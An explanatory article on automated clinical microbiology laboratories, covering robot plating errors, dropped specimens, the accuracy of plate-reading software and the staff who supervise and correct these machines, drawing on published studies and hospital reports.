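# Human supervision of automated clinical microbiology: machine errors, dropped specimens and the staff who correct them

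## What does an automated microbiology laboratory do, and what is left to people?

Clinical microbiology is the branch of laboratory medicine that looks for the bacteria and fungi causing a patient's illness. Its main method is culture. A technologist, the trained worker who reads the results, spreads a little of the specimen (urine, a swab, a piece of tissue) on a culture plate, a dish of nutrient jelly called agar. The plate spends a night in a warm incubator, and by morning any bacteria have usually grown into visible colonies. For most of the field's history, people did all of this by hand. In total laboratory automation, linked machines put specimens on plates, move and incubate the plates, and photograph them. Cherkaoui and Schrenzel (2022), in *Total Laboratory Automation for Rapid Detection and Identification of Microorganisms*, date the first such system to 2006. Software now also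 sorts many of the photographs by whether anything has grown.

St. Paul's Hospital in Vancouver had been running such a line for two months when The Canadian Press reported on it in January 2024. That story is the source for both CTV News' *Robots Tarzan and Jane, aided by AI, take over repetitive tasks* and Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Tarzan and Jane automate labwork at St. Paul's Hospital* (2024). The line is a WASPLab, made by the Italian company Copan, which named its two robots Tarzan and Jane. A donor paid the $1 million cost. The line handled up to 70% of the specimens in a laboratory that receives more than 145,000 a year from British Columbia and the Yukon. Tarzan picks up each tube and scans the barcode, and Jane puts a precise volume of the specimen on the plate. Marc Romney, the hospital's head of medical microbiology and virology, was pleased with the robots but said they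 occasionally make errors and that Tarzan had dropped tubes. "We have to have humans there to correct those mistakes when they occur," he said.

The story gives no error rate beyond "occasionally". Seventy per cent of 145,000 is about 100,000 specimens a year, or some 280 a day. Romney's remarks are consistent with one mishap in a thousand, which would affect about a hundred specimens a year at that volume, or one in ten thousand, which would affect about ten.

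Later accounts do not fill the gap, because none includes a count of errors. Providence Health Care's *A Western Canadian first*, an undated article by the hospital's operator, describes plans for two WASPLabs, including the current one, at the new St. Paul's building. In it, Romney estimates that the two will process up to 85% of clinical specimens and says they will always need supervision. As of April, Providence Health Care (2026) still gave 2027 as the opening year, and Daily Hive's *Inside the new St. Paul's Hospital as it nears its final year* reports that the first patients are due in the spring of that year.

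The two descriptions of the software also differ. According to the news story, the artificial intelligence discards negative plates and reports positive ones. According to the hospital's article, it pre-sorts the plates and alerts staff when a result needs more analysis. The difference is important for supervision because a technologist might never look at a negative plate if the news story is right, but might still glance at all of them if the hospital's article is.

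### Three product families

Kim's *Understanding Laboratory Automation in Clinical Microbiology* and Mencacci, De Socio and colleagues' *Laboratory automation, informatics, and artificial intelligence* (2023) both list two full automation lines on the market, Copan's WASPLab and Becton Dickinson's BD Kiestra. APAS, from Clever Culture Systems, is a narrower product, which reads plates that people or other machines have already inoculated and incubated.

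| | WASPLab | BD Kiestra | APAS Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the specimen on the plate | WASP robot, with a metal loop | InoqulA, with a rolling magnetic bead | Outside the product |
| Incubation | Built in, 795 to 1,590 plates | Built in (ReadA), 1,152 plates | Outside the product |
| Photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plate-sorting software | PhenoMATRIX | Imaging applications in Synapsys | Built in |
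| Picking colonies for further tests | Colibrí, an add-on | IdentifA, an add-on | Outside the product |

The loop and the bead both drag the specimen across the agar until the bacteria lie far enough apart to form separate colonies. Colonies that run together have to go onto a fresh plate before anyone can test them, which takes extra time. Mencacci and colleagues cite studies in which the WASP robot separated colonies better than technologists did by hand, and others in which the Kiestra bead did better than both on specimens with several kinds of bacteria.

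The errors that can occur in a laboratory also depend on which product it uses. With APAS, people still make the plating errors, and the machine adds only errors in handling and reading plates. With a full line, errors can occur in handling tubes, on the conveyor and in reading images on the screen.

### One urine specimen, from tube to report

In *Total Laboratory Automation Versus Manual Processing in Urine Culture Inoculation and Interpretation*, Alzahrani, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) processed 300 urine specimens at a Riyadh hospital both on a BD Kiestra line and by the manual routine. They describe the routine in enough detail to follow a single tube through it.

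The urine arrives in a small vacuum tube with boric acid, a preservative. A technologist loads the tube onto the line in a rack, scans barcodes, checks that the specimens are in the right order, stocks the machine with blank plates and starts the run. The machine reads the tube's barcode to identify the tests the doctor ordered, selects the matching kinds of agar and labels each plate with its own barcode. At St. Paul's the robots also unscrew the cap, a motion that Romney links to repetitive strain injuries in staff. The barcode ties every later result to a patient, so if somebody put the wrong label on the tube at the bedside, the error goes through the line uncorrected.

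Next comes plating. The machine draws a fixed volume of urine and streaks it over the agar. The volume matters because laboratories report urine results as colony-forming units per millilitre (CFU/mL), on the assumption that each colony grew from one bacterium or one clump:

CFU/mL = colonies on the plate × 1,000 ÷ microlitres plated

With the 1-microlitre loop common in manual work, each colony on the plate represents 1,000 CFU/mL. Kiestra plates 10 microlitres, so each colony represents 100 CFU/mL. The Riyadh team's threshold for a positive culture was 100,000 CFU/mL, or 100 colonies on the manual plate and 1,000 on the automated one. A plate with 1,000 colonies is crowded, so a reader estimates the number more than counts it. Alzahrani and colleagues themselves caution that the difference in volume may affect both the counts and how people interpret them.

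The machine saves the most handling at this front end. In the manual routine a technologist touched each plate at least three times before incubation, whereas nobody touched it with Kiestra. For a batch of 25 tubes, median set-up and clean-up time fell from 11 minutes 6 seconds to 2 minutes 30 seconds for technologists with ten or more years' experience, and from 14 minutes 37 seconds to 3 minutes 15 seconds for those with less than two. Each median comes from only six batches. A Becton Dickinson engineer was on site during working hours, although the line needed no repair during the study. The timings also excluded reading, so they measure the labour saved at the bench but not the labour of supervision.

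Kim notes that staff must put non-liquid specimens on plates by hand before the automated line can take them. Cherkaoui and Schrenzel's laboratory in Geneva used its WASPLab to process 97% of the specimens it classed as automatable. The other 3%, such as catheters and pieces of orthopaedic implants, needed manual preparation.

A conveyor then carries the urine plate into an incubator, kept at 35 to 37 °C in Riyadh. The doors stay shut, so the temperature is steadier and growth is faster than in an incubator that staff open all day. A camera photographs the plate on entry and again at times set by the laboratory, which in Riyadh are 18 and 24 hours. People have nothing to do at this stage unless something breaks. That is much of the attraction for St. Paul's, where tubes from the Yukon arrive late in the evening, when few staff are on duty. The tubes used to wait until morning, but technologists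 now load most of them at once and go on with other work. As a result, the line does some of its plating when the fewest people are there to supervise it.

People still matter most in reading the plates. In Riyadh, technologists looked at the photographs themselves and decided which plates to discard and which to work up. They can enlarge an image, compare it with earlier ones and, if in doubt, have the physical plate sent to the bench. Cherkaoui and Schrenzel, who favour automation, warn that colonies look quite different on a screen and that technologists need time to adapt. Software such as PhenoMATRIX can make a first pass, sorting urine cultures into no growth, insignificant growth, growth and mixed growth under rules that each laboratory can adjust. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automation and artificial intelligence in the clinical microbiology laboratory*, describe this stage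 as still under development and judge that most such models only assist a human reader. Laboratories can nonetheless buy the software and use it on patients' specimens, as St. Paul's does.

Once a urine plate shows growth, a person or a machine must pick a colony and prepare it for testing. Copan's Colibrí picks colonies with a pipette. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in March 2023 for colonies "designated by the operator", according to Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records, so a technologist chooses which colony the robot picks. But Kim also describes PhenoMATRIX TAG, software that marks the colonies for Colibrí according to rules the laboratory has written, and the hospital's article on St. Paul's mentions automatic tagging there too. With tagging, technologists use their judgement earlier, when the rules are written.

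Laboratories usually identify a colony with a mass spectrometer, which measures the colony's proteins and compares the pattern with a database of known organisms. Mencacci and colleagues report that a prototype of Kiestra's IdentifA, a robot that prepares colonies for this step, did better than manual preparation for the common gut bacteria that cause most urinary infections, but not for streptococci, some staphylococci and yeasts.

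The last test shows which antibiotics stop the organism. Colibrí can prepare a bacterial suspension of standard density for a separate testing instrument. Copan's Radian system instead spreads the bacteria over a plate, drops paper disks of antibiotic onto it and later measures the clear rings where nothing grew. In Geneva, the disk method agreed with the laboratory's established instrument, the Vitek 2, on 99.1% of results across 718 bacterial strains. Where the two differed on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the Vitek 2 had wrongly classified resistant strains as treatable. Geneva had put off an earlier version of the disk system because of recurrent mechanical trouble.

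Cherkaoui and Schrenzel insist that skilled technologists must interpret both the identification and the antibiotic results. The speed of the whole line therefore depends on when they work. *Impact of Total Laboratory Automation on Turnaround Times for Urine Cultures* reports that the Geneva WASPLab photographed plates at set intervals each day of incubation, but identification and antibiotic testing took place only between about 8 a.m. and 4.30 p.m. A plate with obvious growth at 6 p.m. was not tested until the next day's shift. Once someone has approved the findings, the laboratory's information system sends the report to the ward.

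### Measuring a misread plate

Studies of plate reading compare the software's call on each plate with a reference, normally the reading of one or more people. One example is the trial behind the FDA's first decision on APAS, in October 2016. It tested the APAS Compact, an older model into which the operator feeds plates one at a time. The FDA's memorandum is available as Innolitics' *APAS Compact with Urine Analysis Module*. The manufacturer, Clever Culture Systems, submitted the data. The analysis covered 9,224 leftover urine specimens from three sites, one in the United States, all from patients with suspected uncomplicated urinary infections. Three microbiologists read the same plates without seeing the software's results or one another's.

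| | Panel saw growth | Panel saw no growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software called it positive or for review | 6,580 | 425 |
| Software called it negative | 69 | 2,150 |

The reader correctly identified 6,580 of 6,649 truly positive plates, a sensitivity of 99.0%, and 2,150 of 2,575 truly negative plates, a specificity of 83.5%. Designers of such software deliberately accept the lower specificity because a setting that detects nearly all growth will also flag a fair number of smudges and specks.

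Before throwing negative plates away, a laboratory director would want to know what proportion of them are really negative. This is the negative predictive value, which sensitivity and specificity alone do not give. Here it was 96.9% (2,150 of 2,219), so about one in every 32 plates that the software called negative had growth on it. The value was this low despite a sensitivity of 99.0% because 72% of the specimens in this trial grew something, which left few true negatives relative to the missed positives. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a laboratory where 30% of specimens grow, the negative predictive value would be about 99.5%. A director therefore cannot apply another hospital's value without knowing how often cultures at that hospital are positive.

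The APAS trial counted any growth as positive, and 59 of the 69 misses fell in the lowest category, around 1,000 CFU/mL, which means one colony or a few on these 1-microlitre plates. Many laboratories would not act on so little growth. Of the 4,504 specimens with 10,000 CFU/mL or more, the software missed ten, three of which had 100,000 or more. In the rest of this discussion, a missed positive means a plate with clinically significant growth that a human or software reader calls negative. By that stricter definition, the 2016 software still missed some positives but did considerably better than its headline negative predictive value suggests.

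All of these measures start from the plate, so they can miss earlier errors. Suppose a robot fails to put any urine on the agar. Nothing grows, the software classifies the plate as negative, the panel of microbiologists agrees, and the trial scores a correct result, although the patient may still have an infection. A failure like this, which leaves a plausible but wrong result, is a silent error. Kim reports that the automated processors guard against it with a verification system that confirms they have inoculated each specimen. Tarzan's dropped tubes are visible faults, meaning failures that stop the machine or raise an alarm. Somebody can correct a visible fault, but this causes delay and sometimes requires a second specimen from the patient. Repeating a urine specimen is a nuisance, but if a surgeon removed tissue under anaesthetic, there may be no second specimen. Wang and colleagues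 also point out that a breakdown in an automated line can hold up the laboratory's entire workflow, and that manual fallback may be slow or unavailable.

### What each mistake costs

The FDA's rules for this kind of software list both false negatives and false positives as risks to health. The Federal Register (2017) defines a false negative as a failure to detect growth and a false positive as a wrong call of "Positive" or "Review". A trained microbiologist must review every urine plate that APAS calls positive, but staff may discard the plates it calls negative without another look. A missed positive is therefore less likely to be caught than a false one.

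A missed positive may leave a patient's infection untreated, or leave the doctor still guessing at the treatment. The harm depends heavily on the infection. Mencacci and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of sepsis caused by Gram-negative bacteria, a large class, in which inappropriate antibiotic treatment was associated with a 3.3-fold higher risk of death. That is close to the worst case. A missed bladder infection in an otherwise healthy adult will more often mean a few more days of symptoms and a repeat test. Screening swabs look for resistant bacteria in people who may feel well, and a miss there can harm others because the hospital will not isolate a carrier it does not know about. The laboratory may never learn of the error unless the patient comes back.

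False alarms take up technologists' time. The APAS software flagged 425 of the 2,575 plates without growth, about one in six, and a person had to look at each flagged plate. The FDA memorandum concludes that such calls do not increase risks to patients, because follow-up will correct them. That is reasonable for wrong diagnoses, but it leaves out delay. Mencacci and colleagues stress that a prompt negative result lets doctors stop unnecessary antibiotics and release patients from isolation. If the software wrongly flags a plate in the evening and the laboratory does its follow-up work in the daytime, a patient may have to stay in isolation until the next day.

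## How often do the robots drop, jam or mis-plate specimens?

Nobody seems to have published a drop rate for WASPLab or BD Kiestra. Hospitals and manufacturers presumably keep service logs that they could use to calculate one. The published evidence, however, is limited to a few remarks from satisfied users, a trial of a machine that uncaps blood tubes, and some small studies of carry-over (bacteria from one specimen ending up on the next patient's plate) and of how much fluid the robots actually put on the agar.

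### Faults along the line

Copan's sales brochure *Clinical Microbiology Automation Solutions* (2026) lists the checks built into the WASP robot. It gives no recovery steps, so the last column below describes what a technologist would ordinarily do.

| Fault | Does the machine catch it? | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable barcode | Yes. A scanner reads labels anywhere on the tube, and rejected tubes go into a bin | Identify the tube, relabel it and load it again |
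| Cap will not come off | Copan lists an automatic decapper but no alarm for it | Uncap the tube and plate the specimen by hand |
| Tube dropped or spilled | Copan lists no check | Stop the machine, disinfect it, save what is left or ask for another specimen |
| Too little fluid in the tube | Indirectly, if the loop comes up empty | Plate by hand |
| Empty or damaged loop | Yes. A camera inspects the loop | Change the loop if necessary and plate again from the same tube |
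| Plate jammed or misplaced | A jam stops the line; the plate's barcode helps to trace a stray | Clear the jam, find the plate and return it to an incubator |
| Carry-over | No | Nothing, unless the result looks odd enough to repeat |

The camera inspects the loop, so it can miss faults on the agar. *Successfully Automating the Microbiology Laboratory*, by Clark and Tants, describes a fault of this kind at PCL Alverno, an Indiana laboratory serving 25 hospitals. In 2013, while validating two WASPs, technicians noticed that the robot was spreading urine only halfway down the blood agar plates. The agar had probably dried and shrunk, so that the loop no longer reached it properly at its programmed depth. The problem was fixed by a new depth setting and a small change to how the loop dipped into the urine. Beckman Coulter, which sold WASP as part of its range, published the account as a success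 story. But the technicians found the fault while comparing the robot's plates with manual ones, which few laboratories continue to do once a machine is in routine use.

BD's InoqulA draws up fluid with a disposable pipette tip. Copan warns that pipette systems may clog when a specimen is thick or has particles in it, which is plausible, although Copan competes with BD.

WASP recaps tubes after sampling, so a tube that falls on the way out may still be usable. If a tube falls while open, it spills possibly infectious fluid inside the machine, and someone has to reach in. Health Canada lists a recall involving a hazard to staff who do this. On some WASPs, a turntable for broth tubes could rotate with the door open if the lock was damaged, with a very low risk of minor injury.

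A fault inside an incubator affects many patients at once. Sinai Health in Toronto has a written procedure for emptying a WASPLab incubator by hand. Staff turn each carousel, remove the plates in order and sort them by specimen type. Each carousel in the double model holds 850 plates. Plates that have not finished incubating go into ordinary incubators, and staff add two hours to their incubation time to make up for the time lost in unloading and for the incubator doors being opened throughout the day.

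Carry-over is harder to deal with because the stray bacteria grow like any others. WASP handles one tube at a time and sterilises its metal loop with heat, which should prevent most carry-over. *First evaluation of the WASP, a new automated microbiology plating instrument* (2009) tested an early model with 200 tubes, alternating between tubes loaded with bacteria and sterile ones, and found no cross-contamination. Clark and Tants also found none when they ran a heavily loaded specimen and then a sterile one with every combination of instrument and loop.

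These tests were small, however. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The 2009 test had about 100 sterile tubes, so its result is compatible with carry-over in up to 3% of them. That is enough to rule out a badly designed machine, but not a carry-over rate of one in a thousand, which would matter to a laboratory that plates 100,000 specimens a year.

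### What anyone has counted

The closest thing to a breakdown figure for WASPLab comes from the Tor Vergata teaching hospital in Rome, whose laboratories do about 200,000 bacteriology tests a year. In *Laboratory Automation in Microbiology*, Fontana, Favaro and colleagues (2023) say that breakdowns are very rare and that remote support resolves most of them. They report exceptional breakdowns at "an average of one/two years", which could mean one or two a year or one every year or two. Even then, it seems, the laboratory could keep working until an engineer arrived the next morning. The study was designed to measure turnaround times, and these remarks appear in its conclusions without a log or count of breakdowns.

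They also cover only faults serious enough for a call to the support line, and a technologist who can wipe up spilled urine and restart the machine has no reason to call.

Early users in the United States were just as positive. Paul Bourbeau, whose Pennsylvania laboratory had used a WASP since 2008, said that such instruments make essentially no errors unless somebody sets them up wrongly (Paxton, 2011, *Fresh approach to micro*). His examples of errors that no longer happened were a urine specimen with no plates and a patient with two sets. Barcodes are good at preventing such mix-ups, but they don't stop a gripper from slipping.

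Actual counts of mishaps with tubes are available only from blood testing. In *Parameter Evaluation and Application Demonstration of a New Type of Blood Vacuum*, Pu, Pu and colleagues (2019) tested a machine that opens and closes the caps of 50 blood tubes at a time. At five Chinese sites, the overall failure rate was 0.03% in 110,000 tubes, compared with 14% in 10,000 tubes opened and closed by hand.

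The manual figure of 14% is less alarming than it looks because it adds up several kinds of problem, including misplaced caps, caps loose enough to remove with one hand, and any liquid on the outside of the tube or on the gloves. One clumsily handled tube could therefore count more than once. Spills on opening made up 1.9 percentage points of that figure, compared with 0.01% for the machine. The manual total ranged from 4% at one site to 22% at another, which suggests that the sites differed in technique or strictness. Pu and colleagues developed the machine themselves.

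Their 0.03% figure is only a rough guide to a microbiology line. The blood machine just opens and closes caps, on tubes of fairly standard shape. WASP has to pick up a tube, mix it, uncap it, hold it for the loop, recap it and put it down, and it receives urine, stool, sputum and swabs in different containers. Each extra movement is another chance to drop the tube. Pu and colleagues also had no category for dropped tubes.

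Any drop rate for a hospital like St. Paul's is therefore an assumption. Its line handles 101,500 specimens a year, so a rate of one in 10,000 would mean a drop about every five weeks, and one in 1,000 would mean about two a week. The blood machine's 0.03% rate would mean about 30 mishaps of all kinds a year.

Romney's remark about dropped tubes is weak evidence, but it implies that the early drop rate was probably higher than one in 100,000. He made it after two months, when the line could have handled at most about 17,000 specimens. One or two drops would be normal in that many specimens at a rate of one in 10,000, but at one in 100,000 the chance of two or more would be little over 1%. The long-run rate could be lower, because one would expect the most faults when an installation is new.

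A hospital could easily check whether its line drops fewer than one specimen in 10,000. By the same rule of thumb, 30,000 consecutive specimens without a drop would show that it does, and a line of this size processes that many in less than four months. Published evaluations typically cover a few hundred specimens, and 500 without a drop would rule out only rates above about one in 170.

Other mishaps may well outnumber the drops. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* (Mukherjee, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) cites a large university hospital where errors before analysis, such as rejected or misidentified specimens, fell from 0.42% to 0.32% after staff training and changes to procedure. At 101,500 specimens a year, 0.32% would be about 325 errors, three times as many as the higher of the two assumed drop rates would produce. Some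 of the paper's authors work for a robotics company, and they too say that people still handle irregular specimens and sort out exceptions on advanced lines, but they give no figure for how often this happens.

### Specimens that staff cannot ask for again

Most of these faults leave the specimen intact. A loop takes 1 or 10 microlitres from a urine tube that may hold several millilitres, so if the loop was empty or the plate jammed, a technologist can plate again from the same tube, provided somebody notices the fault before the laboratory throws the tube away. Only a spill forces the laboratory to request more urine. The new sample may be less useful, because if the patient has started antibiotics in the meantime, the organism may no longer grow from it.

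Spinal fluid is hard to replace if lost, because a doctor obtains it by putting a needle into the patient's lower back, the volume is small, and suspected meningitis calls for antibiotics at once. Laboratories still load it onto automated lines. Clark and Tants tested a spinal fluid protocol on the WASP, and *Total Laboratory Automation and Three Shifts Reduce Turnaround Time of Cerebrospinal Fluid* describes a Chinese laboratory that installed Kiestra in March 2020 and, as the title indicates, got spinal fluid results sooner with the line and a new shift pattern. The reason to load such a specimen is speed, but there is a small and unmeasured chance of losing it.

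A laboratory can reduce the chance of losing a specimen by splitting it. At Tor Vergata, staff transfer body fluids into a Copan tube before automated processing. If they keep some of the fluid in the original container, a dropped tube only delays the result.

Tissue mostly avoids the problem because staff put it on the plate by hand, although in Copan's streak-only mode the machine then spreads it. In 2011, Steven Dallas, a San Antonio microbiologist whom Paxton interviewed, doubted that any automated system would ever pick up slivers of liver and embed them in agar for a fungal culture. He called automated plating an "80 percent solution" and compared it to a vacuum cleaner without attachments, which works well in the middle of a room but poorly in the corners. He also thought a single spinal fluid was quicker to plate by hand. The machines have improved since then, but staff still put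 tissue on the plate themselves, and the machinery endangers it only once the finished plate goes onto the conveyor.

### The right plate with the wrong amount on it

A robot can also put the right specimen on the right plate but deliver several times more of it than the laboratory assumes. The CFU/mL figure is then too high because the calculation uses the nominal volume.

Iversen, Stendal and colleagues measured this at Hvidovre Hospital in Copenhagen, which owned both makes of robot (*Comparative Evaluation of Inoculation of Urine Samples with the Copan WASP*, 2016). They prepared suspensions of two common urinary bacteria at about 1,000 and 10,000 CFU/mL. They plated each suspension with the robots and with a calibrated pipette as the standard, and repeated the experiment four times. The table gives the mean robot count divided by the pipette count, so a perfect result is 1.0.

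| | *E. coli*, 1,000 CFU/mL | *E. coli*, 10,000 CFU/mL | *E. faecalis*, 1,000 CFU/mL | *E. faecalis*, 10,000 CFU/mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InoqulA, 10 µL | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| WASP, 10 µL loop | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| WASP, 1 µL loop | 11.9 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The WASP's 1-microlitre loop gave counts that were about 5 to 12 times too high on average, and 3 to 24 times too high in single runs. If the bacteria grew equally well however they reached the agar, the loop was delivering roughly 5 to 12 microlitres.

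Iversen and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the loop enters the tube. WASP lowers the loop to a fixed depth, set to reach the fluid in a tube with the minimum fill. The tubes in the study held 4 to 10 millilitres, so the loop went much deeper into full ones. An earlier evaluation had found that WASP counts rose with depth, probably because extra urine clings to the wire. The extra urine matters far more when the intended dose is 1 microlitre than when it is 10. InoqulA detects the surface and lowers its tip 15 millimetres below it, whatever the fill. That detail came from Paul Bourbeau, the early WASP user, who had by then moved to BD.

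A hint of the problem had already appeared in the 2009 evaluation. The WASP produced more significant results than an older plating machine when both used 1-microlitre loops, but not when both used 10-microlitre loops.

The difference affects patients' results. Iversen and colleagues also ran 526 urine specimens through all three set-ups and found a urinary pathogen at 100,000 CFU/mL or more in 77 with InoqulA, 105 with the WASP's small loop and 109 with its large loop. A hospital using that threshold, as the one in Riyadh did, would have changed its report on about 30 of the 526 patients by switching robots. The team did not plate the patients' specimens with the pipette, so nobody can be certain which count was right in each case, although the control experiments suggest InoqulA's counts were more accurate. An inflated count makes a doctor more likely to treat a contaminated specimen as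 an infection.

Copan defends the 1-microlitre loop for routine urines in a brochure that cites the *Manual of Clinical Microbiology* and a US standards body in support, and shows photographs in which the smaller dose gives better-separated colonies. Independent evidence suggests that the larger dose separates colonies better. *Performance of Copan WASP for Routine Urine Microbiology* (Quiblier, Jetter and colleagues, 2019), a Zürich study that Copan hosts on its website, reported significantly more single colonies from 10 microlitres than from 1. In Copenhagen, among specimens with 100,000 CFU/mL or more, the WASP produced at least five separate colonies in 57% with the small loop and 61% with the large one, while the InoqulA did so in all of them.

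Settings may explain part of that gap. Iversen and colleagues used one of the WASP's single-streak patterns, but the robot has others that sterilise the loop and change direction between sections of the plate. *Evaluation of automated streaking patterns in urine culture for clinical workflow optimization* notes that earlier studies had not compared all the built-in patterns on the same specimens. A fair comparison would use each robot's best pattern, but the people best placed to run one often have ties to a manufacturer. Noorbakhsh and Novak-Weekley (2021), in *Comparison of Copan WASP® versus BD Kiestra InoqulA® in Isolating Colonies*, compared the two robots on 294 cloudy urines. One of the two authors worked for Copan, and their abstract states that nobody had published such a comparison, although Iversen and colleagues had done so in 2016.

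The count can instead be too low with swabs. In *Copan Walk Away Specimen Processor (WASP) Automated System for Pathogen Detection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2021) plated genital specimens from 402 pregnant women in Shanghai both by WASP and by hand. The WASP plates averaged 174 colonies, against 423 on the manual plates, and grew slightly fewer kinds of bacteria. The two methods used different swabs, and the WASP swab releases the specimen into liquid first, so dilution probably explains much of the shortfall. The difference was small for the organisms that mattered most. Group B streptococcus, which can infect newborns, was found in 17 women by WASP and 20 by hand, and *Candida* in 53 and 54. The WASP plates were also much easier to work from, with separate colonies in 74% of specimens, against 29% by hand.

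Manual plating is not a gold standard either, because a 1-microlitre loop is subject to the same physics whether a person or a robot dips it. In Riyadh, Alzahrani and colleagues found that Kiestra and the manual routine agreed when they sorted urines into broad bands of growth, which is how most laboratories use the counts. Iversen and colleagues consider agreement between methods insufficient and advise evaluators to include a calibrated pipette for every specimen. They also advise laboratories to plate at least 10 microlitres of urine, because they consider a count from the WASP's 1-microlitre loop reliable only to within a factor of ten in either direction.

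## How does the software decide which plates a person must see?

Plate-sorting software combines image recognition with written rules. Image recognition turns a photograph into a list of colonies, with their number, colour and sometimes probable species. The rules then determine what the laboratory does with that list, for instance ignoring a urine culture with fewer than ten colonies. Engineers tune or train the image recognition, while laboratory staff set the rules, much as they would for a new technologist. A mistake in either can cause the software to sort a plate incorrectly.

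### From photograph to colonies

Copan's software compares photographs of each plate taken before and after incubation, and treats any change as possible growth. A label, scratch or speck of dust should appear in both photographs and so not count as a change. *Evaluation of WASPLab Software To Automatically Read chromID CPS Elite Agar* (Faron, Buchan and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in Milwaukee of the urine version, which used images taken at 0 and 18 hours.

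Two of the 1,581 urines in that study show why the early image is useful. Technologists recorded 102 and 104 colonies on these plates, while the software counted 5 and 6. A second look at the images found 3 and 4 colonies, plus scattered tiny spots that were already there at time zero. The technologists may have counted dust, read a different plate from the same specimen, or looked hours later when more colonies had grown. Nobody could check which explanation was right because the laboratory had thrown the plates away.

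Residue from the specimen is harder to remove because a smear can colour the agar even when no bacteria grow. *Evaluation of PhenoMATRIX® PLUS for the culture-based rectal screening* reports that the software classified about 8% of plates as positive only because of this residue.

APAS receives plates after incubation, so it has no earlier images for comparison. It photographs each plate from above and below (Chiu, Kuo and colleagues, 2022, *Comparison of the APAS Independence Automated Plate Reader System*), and the software must distinguish growth from background using only those images.

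The software must also separate the colonies from one another. The best-documented method is DeepColony, a research system built by the University of Brescia and Copan (Signoroni, Ferrari and colleagues, 2023, *Hierarchical AI enables global interpretation of culture plates*). It outlines each patch of growth and estimates how many colonies the patch contains, up to six. It marks patches with more than six as confluent, meaning that the colonies have run together. It uses only well-separated colonies for identification. Crowded colonies compete for nutrients and stay small, and those near the rim catch reflections, so both may look atypical of their species.

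### Colour and shape

Colour is the simplest guide to what has grown. On the chromogenic agar in the Milwaukee study, *E. coli* colonies are red to burgundy, enterococci are turquoise and the *Proteus* group is brown. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* (Faron, Buchan and colleagues, 2016) describes how Copan's software uses colour to screen for this bacterium, known as MRSA. The software gives each pixel three numbers, for hue, saturation and brightness, which place it at a point in a three-dimensional space. The developers draw a "bubble" in that space around the target colour, and the software flags the plate if the colour of any new growth falls inside it.

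People set a colour limit like this by hand, although Copan sells PhenoMATRIX as artificial intelligence. *State-of-the-art in automated image-based species identification systems* (Weber, Hussen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the 2019 urine software as mainly rule-based image analysis, with some early machine learning to find colonies.

Colour is much less useful for telling species apart on ordinary blood agar, so software also has to rely on size, shape and texture. DeepColony does this with neural networks, programs that pass an image through layers of small filters. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to combinations of these. The network learns what each species looks like from examples instead of written descriptions. Signoroni and colleagues trained it on colonies whose species a mass spectrometer had already identified, and the training adjusted the filters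 until the network's labels matched. Their full collection held 26,213 colony images. For each colony, the network ranks 32 possible species and scores each one.

Another network then compares the colonies on the same plate, groups those that look alike and averages their scores. This raised the share of colonies whose top-ranked species was correct from 83.4% to 90.6%.

The grouping can also change what happens to a plate. The laboratory in Albuquerque that supplied the urine cultures for testing DeepColony calls a plate positive if it has ten or more colonies of only one or two kinds. With three or more kinds, it calls the plate contaminated, unless a single pathogen exceeds 50 colonies. On one sample plate, the network at first labelled eight colonies as four different species, which would ordinarily mean contamination. After grouping there were two kinds, so the plate was positive. The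 name of the smaller group remained doubtful, with a score of 0.38 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and 0.32 for *Citrobacter freundii*, but the rule depends only on the number of kinds, and a later test can settle the name.

### The rules a laboratory writes

Software can count every colony correctly and still miss a positive culture because of its rules. *Use of Digital Image Analysis to Interpret Urine Cultures*, a poster by Faron, Buchan and colleagues on Copan's website, compared the WASPLab software with technologists on 13,465 urines from three American sites. The software called 108 cultures negative that the laboratories considered positive. In 105 of these, the software applied the general threshold when the laboratory had a lower one for that kind of patient or specimen, such as urine from a catheter.

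To handle those 105 correctly, the software needed a rule for catheter urines and data showing which urines came from catheters. Better image recognition would not have helped. Copan's feature list for PhenoMATRIX includes expert rules and "LIS data mining", the use of patient data from the laboratory information system. A rule for catheter urines works only if the person who ordered the test recorded the source of the urine.

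The software also creates extra work when it lacks rules that technologists use. In the same study, it flagged 1,192 cultures that technologists did not pursue. For 978 of these, the technologists had applied rules about the organisms present, for example that a urine sample with many kinds of bacteria, or only normal skin bacteria, needs no further testing.

Even the wording of a threshold can change a plate's classification. A plate with exactly ten colonies counts as growth in Albuquerque, where the rule is to dismiss plates with "fewer than 10", but not under the poster's rule, which is to flag plates with "more than 10".

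The table compares how three systems handle urine. The PhenoMATRIX categories come from *Improving turnaround times with artificial intelligence in microbiology* (Davidson, Heinstein and colleagues, 2026), a study at two Canadian laboratories with one author from Copan.

| | PhenoMATRIX | APAS Independence | DeepColony (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Before and after incubation | After incubation, from above and below | After 17 to 23 hours |
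| Basis for recognition | Change between images, colour, and colony shape in newer functions | Machine learning, with a module for each use | Several neural networks |
| Categories | No growth; fewer than 10 colonies; more than two colony types; particular colours | No growth; below 10,000 CFU/mL; 10,000 or more with one main organism; review | No significant growth; positive; contaminated |

Copan now lists "deep colony morphological recognition" among PhenoMATRIX's functions, which suggests that some of the DeepColony research has reached customers. Copan warns in the same list that some of the functions lack FDA clearance.

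Less is public about how BD Kiestra's urine application makes decisions. Chiu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that users of both the Copan and the BD software had to confirm no-growth plates themselves. A research network trained on Kiestra images, discussed in *Microbiology 2.0*, works differently from DeepColony. This network, apparently the one Weber and colleagues call BacterioSight, classifies the photograph of the whole plate as negative, contaminated or positive. It learns these categories from plates that people have already read, so its training includes the laboratory's rules. If the laboratory later changed its threshold from 10 colonies to 50, staff could not simply edit a number, and someone would probably have to relabel the images and retrain the network.

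### One plate near the threshold

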